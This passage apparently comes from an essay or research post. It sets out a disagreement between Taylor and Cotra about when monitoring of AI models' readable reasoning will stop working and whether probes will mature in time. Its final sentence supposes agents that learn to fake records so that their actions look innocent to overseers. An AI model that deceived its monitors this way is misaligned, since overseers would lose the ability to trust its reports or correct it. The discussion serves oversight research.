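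Much of the disagreement concerns timing. Taylor is optimistic about monitoring models whose reasoning people can still read, and both Taylor and Cotra expect monitoring to get harder. If probes and other methods mature before that reasoning becomes unreadable, developers can switch to them. Otherwise, developers will have to rely on actions that often look innocent and on records that the agents may have learned to fake.
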